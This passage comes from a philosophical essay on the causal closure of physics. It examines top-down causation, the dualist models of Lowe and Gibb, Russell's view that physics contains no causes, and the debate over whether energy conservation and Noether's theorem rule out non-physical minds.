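where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. The "filling factor" ν is the number of electrons divided by the number of quantum states available to them at the lowest energy level. In the fractional effect, it is a fraction such as 1/3. Because electrons repel each other, one might expect them to settle into a crystal, but they form a liquid. Pinheiro da Silva argues that the repulsion between pairs of electrons does not determine which of the two will form.

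In theory, the shape of the surface also matters. When ν = 1/k, the number of different lowest-energy states is

D = kᵍ,

where g is the number of holes in the surface. For ν = 1/3, there is one such state on a sphere and three on a doughnut. Yet two electrons five nanometres apart repel each other equally strongly on both surfaces. Pinheiro da Silva concludes that the overall shape makes a difference that local forces cannot explain.

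The example shows that there is more to microphysics than the force between two neighbouring electrons, but not that one complete microscopic state can lead to different results. By his own account, the liquid forms because quantum correlations give it slightly less energy than the crystal. Physicists get that result by applying quantum mechanics to all the electrons together, without adding a structure that selects the liquid. The filling factor depends on the number of electrons and the strength of the field. The doughnut and the sphere differ in where electrons can go, and a physicist has to specify this before solving the equation. If the doughnut allows three lowest-energy states, the one the electrons occupy depends on how they got there.

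His other example is RNase P, an enzyme that trims the transfer RNA molecules cells use to build proteins. In bacteria, a strand of RNA about 400 units long does the trimming. In the mitochondria and chloroplasts of plants, a protein does the same job by different chemistry. When researchers removed the bacterial RNA from *E. coli* and inserted the gene for the plant protein, the bacteria reproduced normally. Pinheiro da Silva argues that the cell's need for trimmed RNA acts as a "selection rule" that explains why cells keep these molecules and not others.

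The cell's need explains why two such different molecules are both good enough. But a bacterium with neither molecule dies through ordinary chemistry, and the need adds nothing to that chemistry. Someone who knew the position and state of every molecule in the culture could work out which cells would die without knowing what the enzyme was for.

Pinheiro da Silva's own version of closure makes the difficulty worse, because it requires every fundamental physical effect to have "a sufficient physical cause at the fundamental level". If that cause is sufficient, a structure has nothing left to select. One solution is to treat a structure as particles whose arrangement matters. David Yates defends a view of this kind, in which the complete physical facts determine the structure. Pinheiro da Silva finds this view too limited, but it is easier to reconcile with closure than his own.

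The other solution is to change the physics. William Simpson proposes a "context field", which adds new terms to the equations for particles. These terms depend on the particles' large-scale surroundings, so structure would have a causal effect. But unless the new terms reproduce the standard predictions exactly, particles in some surroundings would move differently from what quantum mechanics predicts. Physicists could look for this difference, as they could for the effects of Carroll and Parola's "filter function".

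### A mind that connects separate causes

Lowe starts from the idea of a coincidence. A man walks past a neighbour's house just as the wind dislodges a roof slate, which falls on his head and kills him. The death is a coincidence because the causes of the man's being there had nothing to do with the causes of the slate's fall. It would not have been a coincidence if a jealous neighbour had set up a tripwire.

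Lowe thinks bodily movements look like coincidences to neuroscientists. When they trace a movement back through the brain, they find many apparently separate chains of events and cannot see what explains why the chains meet. He suggests that a non-physical mental event connects them. His dualism is emergentist because he allows that physical events ultimately produce every mental event.

In Lowe's model, two brain events occur first, followed by their physical effects together with a mental event M. These lead to two further brain events, which cause the movement. The movement has a sufficient physical cause at the beginning and again just before it happens, but not when M occurs. A scientist could identify every physical event in the sequence and correctly say that some of them were sufficient for the movement. According to Lowe, M would be invisible to her, and the two causal chains would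 seem to meet by coincidence.

But someone with good enough instruments could detect the gap. If M made a difference, a prediction from the complete physical state at that moment would be wrong, as in Goff's case of the superintelligence. The model therefore satisfies the simplest version of closure but contradicts the Core Theory.

Lowe's reason for introducing M is also weak. The tripwire that would have removed the coincidence was a physical object, and the connections between neurons, shaped by growth and learning, could likewise make separate chains converge. Lowe cites no recording of a convergence that these connections leave unexplained.

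Lowe also offers a subtler model that satisfies a stronger principle, that the immediate causes of every physical event are physical. In this model, the mental event causes the fact that certain brain events cause the movement, but it does not cause any of those brain events. Lowe illustrates this with a physical world that has no first moment, in which every event has a sufficient earlier physical cause. God might still have chosen for this world to exist instead of another. That choice would explain why the world contains these causes and effects, without being one of the causes in the series.

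A human decision is different because it occurs within a world that already exists. Suppose the same brain events had occurred without the decision. If the arm would still have gone up, the decision made no difference. If it would have stayed down, the brain events were not sufficient, and closure as usually stated is false. Lowe's principle allows the second case because it does not require anything to have a sufficient physical cause. He answers the objection that minds could then change the laws of physics by saying that some physical causes may not operate by laws at all. That may be possible, but it means giving up the regularity that physicists have found everywhere else.

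Lowe could say instead that earlier brain events always produce the decision along with the later brain events, so that one never occurs without the other. Then no experiment could distinguish his view from physicalism. He asks why anyone should identify the decision with a brain event that nobody has found. This is a fair challenge, but it also applies to his own view, because nobody has found a non-physical decision.

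### A mind that removes obstacles

Gibb's proposal in *The Causal Closure Principle* builds on her example of the vase, in which pressing a button destroys the barrier that would have stopped the rock. Philosophers call this double prevention, because one event prevents another from preventing something.

In Gibb's mental example, a man named Fred has pins and needles in his hand. One neuron causes a second to fire, which makes his hand move. His desire to keep still would stop the second neuron from causing the movement, but a stronger desire to move his hand prevents the first desire from taking effect. Without the stronger desire, his hand would have stayed still. Yet only neurons cause the movement, so even strong closure is true. If Gibb is right, the causal argument for physicalism fails, because it assumes that a mental event can affect a movement only by causing it.

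This depends on what causation is. Gibb relies mainly on the powers theory, which says that things cause effects by exercising their powers. A missing barrier has no powers, so its absence cannot cause anything. But on some other theories, a cause is roughly anything the effect depends on. Pressing the button is then a cause of the breakage, and Fred's desire is a cause of his hand moving. If the desire is non-physical, strong closure is false after all. Gibb points out that Kim thought the debate about mental causes should be about production and not mere dependence, so she can at least use her argument against him.

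A more serious problem is that blocking a movement seems to be a physical effect. To keep Fred's hand still, his desire for stillness would have to do something like stop the second neuron from firing. A non-physical event would then have caused a physical one. Gibb accepts that this would violate closure but argues that it never happens. In her revised model, an earlier brain event causes both the firing of the first neuron and the desire to move, so whenever the second neuron fires, the desire to move is already present to counteract the desire for stillness.

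This answer keeps the model consistent with closure but gives the mind a very small causal role. The desire for stillness has a power over neurons that it never exercises. Fred's desire to move only counteracts the desire for stillness, which never occurs without it. If neither desire had existed, the same neurons would have moved the hand in the same way.

The model also seems to need an opposing desire in every case. Someone who reaches for a glass of water usually has no wish to keep still. Unless some other mental event would have blocked the movement, the desire for water has nothing to prevent and so makes no difference. Most people would say that wanting the water mattered as much here as wanting to move did in Fred's case.

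Gibb argues that neuroscientists could not discover the role of such desires, because there would be no gaps in the chain of neurons. A stronger version of closure could also exclude non-physical enabling events, but she doubts that anyone could find evidence for it. She is right that a recording of the neurons would not refute her model, but it would not support it either, and physicalists can explain the same recording without the additional events. The choice between her model and physicalism depends on how much weight one gives to simplicity and on whether there are other reasons to think that desires are non-physical.

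### Which proposals could an experiment test?

Some of these proposals change the predictions of physics, while others change only the description of what happens. Two could do either, depending on how their defenders work out the details.

| Proposal | Relation to known physics | What an observer could find |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis's constraints | Reinterprets it | Nothing that Rovelli would not also expect |
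| Pinheiro da Silva's structures | Reinterprets it if microscopic causes are sufficient; contradicts it if structures change the odds | In the second case, outcomes with unexpected frequencies |
| Lowe's connecting event | Contradicts it | Neurons that depart from what their physical circumstances predict |
| Lowe's cause of a causal fact | Contradicts it if the same brain events can occur without the decision; otherwise reinterprets it | In the first case, different movements after the same brain events |
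| Gibb's double prevention | Reinterprets it | Nothing |

Supporters of top-down causation have wanted it to be more than a new description. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) set out to develop it into a scientific programme with predictions and experimental tests. The enzyme-swap experiment in *E. coli* shows how hard such tests are to design. Its result was striking, but someone who accepts closure would also expect bacteria to survive with any molecule that trims their RNA well enough.

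A decisive experiment would hold the complete microscopic state fixed and change only the higher-level context. If Rovelli is right about chess, nobody could do this with the contexts that interest Ellis, because changing the rules means changing the players' brains. A non-physical mental event, however, could in principle vary while the physical state stayed the same. Experimenters cannot put a whole brain into the same state twice, but they can record from a few neurons and check whether the physical inputs account for the firing. Such recordings could count against Lowe's connecting event more directly than against the other proposals here.

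## The case that physics contains no causes to close

Defenders and opponents of closure usually agree that physical events have causes, but disagree about whether all of those causes are physical. Some philosophers of physics reject the shared assumption because they think fundamental physics describes no causes. In their view, the question of whether closure is true is badly posed.

### Russell's argument

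In *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), Russell pointed out that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy. He called the philosophers' law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and compared its survival to that of the monarchy.

The law he had in mind is that the same cause always has the same effect. Suppose that putting a penny in a ticket machine causes a ticket to come out. Some time must pass between the two events, and an earthquake could upset the machine in that time, so the penny is not enough for the ticket. We could include in the cause the absence of an earthquake and of everything else that might interfere. But the cause would then grow to include the whole surroundings, and a cause that complicated will almost certainly never occur again.

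Physicists use laws of a different kind. For bodies that attract each other by gravity, Newton's law gives the acceleration of each body from the positions of all of them. Anyone who knows the positions and velocities at a time t₁ can calculate them at any other time t₂:

S(t₂) = F(S(t₁), t₂ − t₁).

Here S is the state of the whole system, and F comes from the law. Nothing in the formula requires t₂ to be later than t₁. An astronomer can start from tonight's sky and calculate an eclipse in the next century or one in antiquity. Russell concluded that the future determines the past in exactly the same sense that the past determines the future. People think of a cause as coming first and bringing about its effect, but the formula has no such direction.

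### One second from now

Suppose a physicist wants to calculate what will happen one second from now at a point in the arm of the student who is about to ask a question. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the result can depend on anything now within that distance of the point. The physicist would therefore need the exact state of everything in a sphere that contains the whole Earth and extends more than three quarters of the way to the Moon. In Newton's physics, which has no speed limit, she would need the state of the universe.

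The activity in the student's motor cortex occupies a tiny part of the sphere and is not sufficient by itself for the movement, because the laws allow an enormous explosion elsewhere in the sphere to reach the arm first. The laws do not single out any other part of the sphere as the cause either. And if they work equally well in both directions of time, the state of a similar sphere one second after the movement determines the movement just as well. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* applies this to President Kennedy's death, arguing that in terms of fundamental physics, Oswald's shot was no more the cause than the 1993 baseball World Series.

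In *Isolation and folk physics*, Elga (2005) uses a rock on a desk to explain how everyday causes still have a basis in physics. Strictly, what the rock does in the next twentieth of a second depends on the exact state of the whole Earth. But the nuclear forces fade beyond atomic distances, few large objects carry a strong electric charge, and the gravitational pull of distant masses hardly changes from moment to moment. The remaining small differences in outside influences are very unlikely to alter the rock's rough behaviour, so we can treat the rock as isolated and say that a push was enough to move it.

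Other systems are far more sensitive. Elga imagines a device that beeps or whistles depending on which way a floating speck of dust last drifted. Moving a one-pound rock on the Moon by a foot would soon change the whole sequence of sounds. Yet nobody could predict the sounds better than by giving each a 50 per cent chance. If some neurons are similarly sensitive, physiologists can likewise give them stable chances of firing.

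The local causes that physiologists look for are therefore only approximately sufficient, and only while nothing unusual arrives from outside. The only strictly sufficient physical cause of the raised arm is the state of everything within a sphere much larger than the Earth, and hardly anyone would call that a cause.

Russell's claim about physics is stronger than the example requires, and not everyone accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* points out that experiments on certain particles have shown that the fundamental laws are not perfectly symmetrical in time. Physicists also reason about causes. Those who reported gravitational waves in 2016 inferred from matching signals at detectors in Washington and Louisiana that two black holes had collided. To derive the collision from the laws alone, they would have needed to know the state of a region many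 light-years across. Weaver (2025), in *Causation in Physics*, argues from the successes of experimental physics that some of the best physical theories require causation. Russell himself changed his mind. Frisch (2020), in *Notes to Causation in Physics*, quotes him as writing in 1927 that "all science rests upon induction and causality". The objection to closure is more secure if it is only that the fundamental laws do not mention causes, even if physicists reason about causes when they apply them.

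### Causes as things one could manipulate

If the laws of physics do not mention causes, we need some other account of what people mean when they say that smoking causes cancer. The most widely discussed recent one is the interventionist account, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed. On this account, X causes Y if changing X, without affecting Y by some other route, would change Y. For example, smokers often have stained fingers, so people with stained fingers get lung cancer more often than others. Scrubbing off the stains would not lower anyone's risk, but giving up smoking would.

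A causal model contains an equation for each variable that depends on others in the model:

xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ).

Here paᵢ stands for the direct causes of xᵢ, and uᵢ for disturbances from outside the model. The sign := means that the left side gets its value from the right side, not the reverse, and so represents the causal direction that Russell could not find in physics. To represent an intervention on xᵢ, a researcher removes the equation for xᵢ, sets xᵢ to a chosen value and works out what happens to the other variables.

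The interventionist account of causation suits a brain or an economy, because someone can intervene from outside. A surgeon, for example, can stimulate a patient's motor cortex and see whether the arm moves. The account suits the universe as a whole much less well because, as Pearl observes, the universe has no outside from which to intervene. Even within a limited system, some interventions are impossible, such as switching off the gravity between two bodies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that the laws of physics are rules for limited systems, which would make causes easier to find in physics.

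On the interventionist account, a cause must make a difference to its effect but need not be sufficient for it. Closure requires a sufficient cause, so it is not a thesis about causes in this sense. Someone could accept everything interventionists have discovered about brains without having any opinion on closure.

### Tiehen's challenge to the inductive argument

Melnyk's inductive argument starts from physical effects for which scientists have found sufficient physical causes. Tiehen objects that if fundamental physics contains no causes, it cannot supply any such examples. The argument would then lose much of the evidence that one might have expected physics to provide.

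The loss is fairly small. Melnyk takes most of his evidence from chemistry, molecular biology and physiology, where researchers do identify causes. Tiehen allows that such sciences might fill the gap, and they cover the part of closure that matters most for behaviour.

Tiehen's other objection is that the causal argument is unnecessary if causation is not part of fundamental physics. Physicalists would then have to explain how causation fits into a physical world, just as they have to explain how consciousness does. They cannot use the causal argument for this, because it counts against non-physical things by implying that they have no effects, and a causal relation is not itself a cause that needs effects. When striking a match causes it to light, the relation between the two events does not help light the match. Physicalists therefore need another argument that causation is physical, and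 the obvious one is simplicity, since a purely physical world contains fewer kinds of thing. But if simplicity is a good enough reason to be a physicalist about causation, it should also be a good enough reason to be one about the mind, without the causal argument.

This does not follow so easily. Dualists offer particular reasons for thinking that consciousness is something extra, such as the apparent possibility of a physical duplicate of a person who feels nothing. Few people have comparable reasons for thinking that causation is something extra. Simplicity could therefore be enough to show that causation is nothing extra but not enough to show the same of consciousness, where the causal argument would still be useful. The causal argument also requires bodily movements to have sufficient physical causes, which they could have whether or not causation itself is physical.

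Other physicalists have responded to the same difficulty in different ways. Ney's *Microphysical Causation and the Case for Physicalism* (2016) finds a tension between the empirical case for physicalism, which relies on microphysical causes, and the growing agreement among philosophers of physics that there are none. As Tiehen reports, Ney takes this tension as a reason to keep microphysical causes. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025) notes that Papineau has instead used their absence to support physicalism, on the grounds that particles that cause nothing cannot compete with beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour.

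### Is closure undefined?

In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) go further than Tiehen, arguing that closure is "undefined" in the language of physics because physicists have no term for an asymmetric relation between cause and effect. A thermometer's reading depends on the room's temperature, and forcing the reading up does not warm the room, but an equation linking the two does not express this difference. Newton's f = ma likewise relates force and acceleration without indicating which one an engineer should adjust. To express that acceleration depends on force, and not the reverse, one has to write a := f/m.

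They call a description in terms of states and laws the Physical Stance, and a description in terms of causes the Causal Stance. Determinism belongs to the Physical Stance and closure to the Causal Stance. On their reading, Kim conflated the two, and so treated the fact that physical states determine later ones as if it ruled out mental causes.

Their own model has an upper level, which they call mental, and a lower level, which they call physical. The upper level sets a target, and a feedback mechanism measures how far the lower level is from that target and adjusts the lower level to reduce the error, roughly as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. The lower level depends causally in part on the upper one, so it is not causally closed. But replacing each causal := with an ordinary equals sign turns the whole system into a deterministic physical system with no outside influences.

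Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are right that closure does not follow from the equations of physics without some account of causation. This does little damage to closure, because those equations do not define "neuron" or "arm" either, yet there are facts about what neurons do to arms. Their model also denies closure only in a special sense of "physical". Its upper level consists of physical components and adds no non-physical forces, so every cause in the model is physical in the ordinary sense, and the model gives no support to dualism. In a related paper, *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) trace closure to the extra assumption that physical determination is all there is to causation. Strong closure may need that assumption, but the version that requires only a sufficient physical cause does not, because it allows other causes alongside the physical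 one.

### Closure under law

A defender of closure can avoid most of this by talking about laws instead of causes, as in Gibb's example of the vase. Let P be the complete physical state, at some earlier time, of everything close enough to affect an event E. Closure under law is the thesis that P and the laws of physics fix either whether E happens or its chance of happening, and that no further fact about that earlier time would change the result. In the example of the arm, P is the state of the sphere. Loewer (2009) relies on a similar idea in *Why is there Anything Except Physics* when he writes that microphysical laws completely specify how the particles in living things evolve.

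Russell had already proposed something close to this. He suggested replacing the law of causality with the principle that the state of the universe at an instant fixes how the motions of its parts are changing. He regarded this principle as a generalisation from experience rather than a necessary truth. He also defined a "mechanical" system as one whose states follow from purely material facts, and left open whether the world is such a system. His objection to causes therefore did not extend to closure under law.

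The thesis could be false, because laws can have gaps. *Must the Fundamental Laws of Physics Be Complete?* (2013) describes two hypothetical kinds of particle whose laws give the chance of each result when they interact at less than one nanometre or more than two. Between those distances, the laws allow interactions but give no chances for their results. Newton's second law has a larger gap because, as *The Principle of Causal Completeness* (2019) points out, it does not specify what the forces are. Closure under law therefore requires a law that specifies all the influences on matter, as the Core Theory's equation does within its range.

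Restated this way, closure has the evidence from physics that Tiehen says is missing. Every successful calculation of a later state from an earlier one is an example of closure under law, whether or not anyone describes it in terms of causes. Nobody has measured the complete state of a sphere a light-second in radius, so physicists can test their laws only because distant things usually make little difference. Russell remarked that if gravity grew stronger with distance, the planets might obey laws just as strict, but nobody could discover them. The new wording doesn't improve the evidence about brains, because nobody can solve the equation for a brain.

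#### Does it exclude an independent mind?

If closure under law is true and two spheres are physically identical, the student's arm has the same chance of going up in both, even if the student wants to ask a question in only one. So a wish that can vary independently of the physical facts makes no difference to what the arm does. This result rules out Lowe's connecting event and any will that shifts the odds in the brain, and it doesn't depend on a theory of causation. Russell's argument therefore doesn't help interactionist dualists who believe in an independently acting mind.

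#### Does it show that mental causes are physical?

Closure under law is weaker here. Many dualists believe that special psychophysical laws connect each brain state with an experience, so minds do not vary independently of brains. On this view the two spheres could not both exist, at least under the actual laws of nature, and closure under law is true.

To examine whether a non-physical experience can cause behaviour, Vaassen (2024), in *Against causal arguments in metaphysics*, asks whether someone who shrieks in pain would have shrieked without the pain. The answer depends on what one keeps fixed. David Lewis's method allows a small exception to the psychophysical law, which removes the pain but leaves the brain state as it was. The person still shrieks, so the pain was not a cause. But if all the laws stay in force, the pain can be absent only if the brain state is absent too. The person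 then does not shriek, so the pain counts as a cause even though it is not physical.

Vaassen gives reasons to prefer the second method, but his main point is that the choice matters little. Under either method, preventing the pain reliably prevents the shriek, which is most of what people want from a cause. He describes himself as a physicalist by temperament but concludes that causal arguments have little force against this kind of dualism.

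If the psychophysical laws hold, nobody can remove the pain and leave the brain state as it was. In this respect the pain differs from the stains on a smoker's fingers, which one can remove without changing the smoking. But the dualist's pain adds nothing to what the brain state already fixes, and many people will feel that a real cause should do more. Supporters of double prevention offer the dualist a different role for the mind, but it has the same limitation.

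Russell noticed a further reason why laws alone cannot settle the question. If each brain state corresponds to exactly one mental state, and vice versa, then mental states determine the course of events just as well as physical ones do. One could in principle work out the whole history of the mind without mentioning matter, and then deduce the history of matter from it. Such a correlation is compatible with mind and brain being identical, with either depending on the other, and with Leibniz's view that mind and body run in parallel.

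A physicalist who starts from closure under law therefore needs another premise. They could appeal to simplicity, arguing that a pain which always accompanies a brain state and changes nothing is unnecessary, or they could draw on the special sciences. Haug (2019), in *No microphysical causation? no problem*, divides the completeness of physics into a causal part and a non-causal part, and argues that together they support physicalism even if microphysics contains no causes. According to Tiehen, the causal part draws on several sciences and the non-causal part on fundamental physics. A physicalist who uses the causal part still has to show that an experience and the brain state it accompanies are not two causes of the same shriek. Vaassen's dualist can answer that they are two causes only in the harmless sense that the shriek depends on both.

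## Do conservation laws rule out non-physical causes?

Philosophers most often cite the conservation of energy to support closure under law. They argue that a non-physical mind would have to change the body's energy to move it, which physics forbids. Leibniz made this objection in the 1690s and wrote that the soul could not act on the body "without a complete derangement of the laws of Nature". Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that the conflict with energy conservation "is widely regarded as the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism". The philosopher Mario Bunge predicted that if dualism were true, physics, chemistry, biology and even economics would collapse. Pitts (2019) quotes all three in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* and argues that the objection is circular.

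*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* reports an argument of Helmholtz's that explains the worry that non-physical causes would violate the conservation of energy. Suppose a life force could switch off a stone's gravity for a moment. Someone could then lift the stone without effort, wait for its weight to return and use its fall to drive a machine. By repeating this, they could run the machine for ever without fuel.

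Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, state the objection in two premises:

1. If non-physical minds influenced the physical universe, its energy would not be constant.
2. The energy of the physical universe is constant, as a matter of physical law.

It follows that non-physical minds do not influence the physical universe. But cosmologists doubt that the universe has a definite total energy, since the sum may be infinite. The argument also has no need of the whole universe if minds act only on brains. A better version is therefore:

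1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains, as a matter of physical law.

For a brain, conservation of energy means that the energy inside it changes only by the amount that crosses its boundary. The total can vary, because a brain constantly takes in fuel from the blood and gives off heat. If a non-physical mind pushed an ion, the ion would gain energy that had not come from anywhere.

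The objection applies to non-physical properties as well as to souls. If the felt quality of a burn helps move the hand away, beyond what the nerves would have done anyway, it too must change the energy or momentum of something in the body.

### How energy is conserved

Physicists express the conservation of energy with the continuity equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0.

Here ρ is the energy per unit volume at a point, and ∂ρ/∂t is the rate at which it rises. J is the flow of energy, and ∇·J is the rate at which energy flows out of the point. The two rates add to zero, so energy can build up at a point only by flowing in from the points around it. Cucu and Pitts compare this to a room where nobody is born or dies, so the number of people changes only when someone walks through a door.

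The equation applies at every point and moment, which makes it stronger than the claim that the total never changes. If some energy vanished in London and the same amount appeared in Paris at that instant, the total would stay the same, but the equation would be false in both cities.

When something outside a system adds energy to it, engineers write a source term s on the right-hand side:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = s.

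An interactionist dualist can say that s is zero almost everywhere but nonzero at certain points in living brains. This answers Bunge's fear of a general collapse, because even if energy is not conserved at every point, it may still be conserved at nearly all of them, including every point in a refrigerator or a star. Where it is not conserved, the discrepancy may be tiny.

### Noether's theorem

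In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether explained where conservation laws come from by proving that each continuous symmetry of the laws of physics has a corresponding conserved quantity. A symmetry here is a change that makes no difference to the laws, such as shifting everything an hour later or a metre to the left. Energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved if they are the same in all places.

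The theorem covers theories that physicists can derive from a function called the Lagrangian, L, which in simple cases is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For a system of particles, the energy E then obeys

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t.

The right-hand side is the rate at which L changes with time when positions and velocities are held fixed. If L does not depend explicitly on time, E is constant.

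Noether also proved the converse, which philosophers have mostly overlooked. If energy is conserved, the laws are the same at all times. So if the laws differ from one time to another, energy is not conserved.

Take a particle with a mass of one gram, at rest and far from anything else. A force from outside the system pushes it with a strength of one newton for one millisecond. The particle accelerates at 1,000 metres per second squared, reaches a speed of one metre per second and travels half a millimetre during the push. The work done is the force times the distance, or 0.0005 joules. The particle's kinetic energy has risen from zero to

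½mv² = ½ × 0.001 × 1² = 0.0005 joules.

The law for this particle is ma = F(t), where F(t) is one newton during that millisecond and zero otherwise. This law changes over time, because an identical particle at rest a minute later would stay at rest. The energy is constant before the push and constant after it.

If a finger pushed the particle, a physicist could include the finger in the system. The finger would lose the energy and momentum the particle gained, and the laws for the two together would be the same at all times. But if a non-physical mind pushed the particle, there would be nothing else physical to include. The 0.0005 joules would be new energy, and the particle would gain momentum without anything recoiling.

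### Is the objection circular?

Cucu and Pitts accept that a non-physical mind would disturb the conservation of energy in the brain. A person's mind presumably acts only on their own brain and only during their lifetime, so the laws for matter would be different at those times and places. By the converse of Noether's theorem, energy and momentum would not be conserved there.

They reject the other premise, that energy is conserved in brains. Noether's theorem gives physicists a reason to expect conservation only where the symmetries hold, and if dualism is true, those symmetries do not hold in brains. Insisting that energy is conserved there therefore assumes that no independent mind acts on the brain, which is what the objection was supposed to prove. Cucu and Pitts call this the conditionality response, because it treats conservation as conditional on no mind acting.

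The familiar evidence for energy conservation does little to rule out non-physical causes. James Joule measured the heat produced by turning a paddle wheel in water, and engineers have tested the law on many machines. Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, remarks that such evidence would be highly relevant if anyone had believed that souls act on steam engines and refrigerators. Even evidence that stomachs and elbows conserve energy would not have surprised Descartes, because he thought of the body as a machine on which the soul acts only through the brain.

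The conditionality response may seem too easy. Someone could equally say that energy is conserved everywhere except on Venus, and dismiss all evidence from other planets. Cucu and Pitts reply that nobody has a reason to make an exception of Venus, whereas dualists have arguments for theirs. That is reasonable, but it makes the response only as good as those arguments. Someone who finds them weak can infer that laws that hold wherever physicists have checked probably hold in brains too. This inference is an induction, not a circular argument, and it has the same weakness as Melnyk's, since most of the evidence comes from places where no dualist expected an exception. The charge of circularity is therefore fair against Dennett and Bunge, who treat the law as settling the matter by itself, but not against those who count the law's success as some evidence.

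In David Lewis's version of the objection, if anything non-physical affects how particles move, then physics as we know it is "wrong", and not merely incomplete. Pitts answers that the dualist is betting against naturalism, and perhaps against neuroscience, but not against physics. Who is right depends on what "physics" includes. A dualist can accept the continuity equation with a source term, which is ordinary physics, but not the claim that the Core Theory's equation includes every influence on the electrons in a brain. Lewis is right that this claim would be wrong if something non-physical affected them, but no conservation law implies the claim.

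Some eminent physicists have not been troubled by the objection. Leonhard Euler, who first wrote down local conservation laws for fluids, firmly believed that the soul acts on the body. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell and others pointed out that a mind would need to supply very little energy, just as a finger on a trigger supplies almost none of the bullet's energy. Butterfield, who has no sympathy for dualism, also rejects the objection in a passage that Pitts quotes. He says that the gains and losses of energy in brains might be too small to measure, though he thinks dualists must show that they would be. He adds that physicists have seriously questioned the conservation of energy more than once, and that one current proposal about the collapse of the wave function violates it.

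### Attempts to keep energy conserved

Most dualists of the past century have denied that a mind would disturb the conservation of energy. Cucu and Pitts think these attempts to respect physics conflict with it more than admitting the disturbance would.

One proposal is that the mind moves energy around without changing the total. Broad thought that mental events might prompt one part of the body to pass energy to another, and Curt Ducasse suggested that whenever energy vanishes at one place, an equal amount appears elsewhere. Ducasse's suggestion is the London and Paris case on a smaller scale. The continuity equation fails at both places, so the energy's reappearance is a second violation and doesn't undo the first. If the energy instead flows from point to point as usual and the mind only steers it, Leibniz's point against Descartes still applies, and some other body has to recoil.

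W. D. Hart proposed that the mind has energy of its own. He imagined a disembodied person who sees by absorbing some of the energy of passing light and converting it, at a fixed rate, into visual experience. He admitted he could not explain the conversion, but said physicists cannot explain how mass turns into energy in an atom bomb either. Cucu and Pitts reply that physicists can state exactly how much energy a given mass yields. Nobody can say what change in a belief would balance the energy of a one-gram weight moving at two metres per second. To answer this, Hart would need equations for the mind like those for an electric field. Beliefs would then change according to those equations, and it is hard to see how anyone could still change their mind for a reason.

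Lowe once suggested that the mind might slightly alter a constant of nature within the brain, such as the charge of the electron or the strength of gravity. He thought this would avoid creating energy. A weight on a shelf shows why it would not. The weight's potential energy is mgz, where m is its mass, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. As Pitts calculates, if g varies with time, the energy changes at the rate

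dE/dt = mz × dg/dt.

The weight has not moved and nothing has touched it, but if g increases, so does its energy.

Cucu and Pitts do the same calculation for a field, since modern physics describes matter in terms of fields. They take the simplest kind, with a single value φ at each point along a line, and let k stand for the constant that the mind alters. The field stores an energy of ½kφ² at each point, besides the energy it has from changing over time and from place to place. After they substitute the equation of motion, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

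∂ρ/∂t + ∂J/∂x = ½φ² × ∂k/∂t.

The right-hand side is a source term. It is zero wherever k is constant, so energy would still be conserved outside brains. Wherever the mind changes k and the field is not zero, energy appears or disappears. A similar calculation shows that momentum is not conserved where k varies from place to place.

Both calculations leave out quantum mechanics, as does this form of Noether's theorem. Cucu and Pitts think this is fair to the objection, because quantum uncertainty could only help the dualist. They add that if energy turned out to be exactly conserved in brains, the dualist's only chance might be a quantum mechanism such as the one in *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*.

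### General relativity

Ulrich Mohrhoff and Robin Collins independently proposed a cleverer answer to the conservation objection, based on general relativity. In that theory, gravity carries energy, but the amount at a given point depends on the coordinates used. Many physicists conclude that gravitational energy has no definite location, and that the theory therefore has no true local law of energy conservation. If they are right, the mind could act on matter without violating such a law.

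Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, argues that general relativity has the opposite effect. Its Lagrangian has infinitely many symmetries in time, so by Noether's theorem it has, at least formally, infinitely many conserved energies. Pitts thinks physicists find the numbers inconsistent only because they assume there is a single energy to describe. He compares them to someone who reads in English that Mary is short and in Spanish that María is tall, and concludes that she has no real height, when Mary and María may be two people.

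This is a minority view, but Pitts has a second argument that does not depend on it. Older theories tolerate influences from outside. One adds the influence to the equations, and some energy appears. Einstein's equations are less tolerant, because they take the same form in all coordinates, and this imposes four conditions at every point, known as the generalised Bianchi identities. Suppose that the mind's influence is a single number Ψ at each point, zero wherever no mind is acting. The conditions then reduce to

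(δS/δΨ) × ∂Ψ = 0.

S is the action, the quantity from which physicists derive the field equations, and δS/δΨ measures how S changes when Ψ changes slightly. The other factor, ∂Ψ, measures how Ψ varies across space and time. At every point, one of the two factors must be zero.

If ∂Ψ is zero everywhere, Ψ has the same value at all times and places. Since Ψ is zero in empty space, it is also zero in brains, and the mind has no effect. If δS/δΨ is zero, either matter and gravity must meet an arbitrary extra restriction or Ψ must obey an equation of its own. In Pitts's example this is the wave equation, so if Ψ was zero before there were any minds, it stays zero.

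Unlike the older objection, this one does not assume that the laws are uniform in brains, but it is easier to avoid. It imposes only four conditions, so an influence with five or more components might satisfy them and still have one component free to do what the mind wants. Pitts calls this way of counting crude. In *On Two Slights to Noether's First Theorem*, Pitts (2022) describes general relativity's resistance to mental causation as finite and says that larger questions of world view tend to outweigh it. Pitts reasons that God could have given souls as many components as they needed, whereas unguided evolution would have had to produce them by luck. The probability of that is hard to estimate. The calculation does show that dualists cannot easily escape the objection by appealing to general relativity, and that anyone who proposes a mental influence has to specify its mathematical form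 before physicists can say whether the theory permits it.

### From conservation to closure

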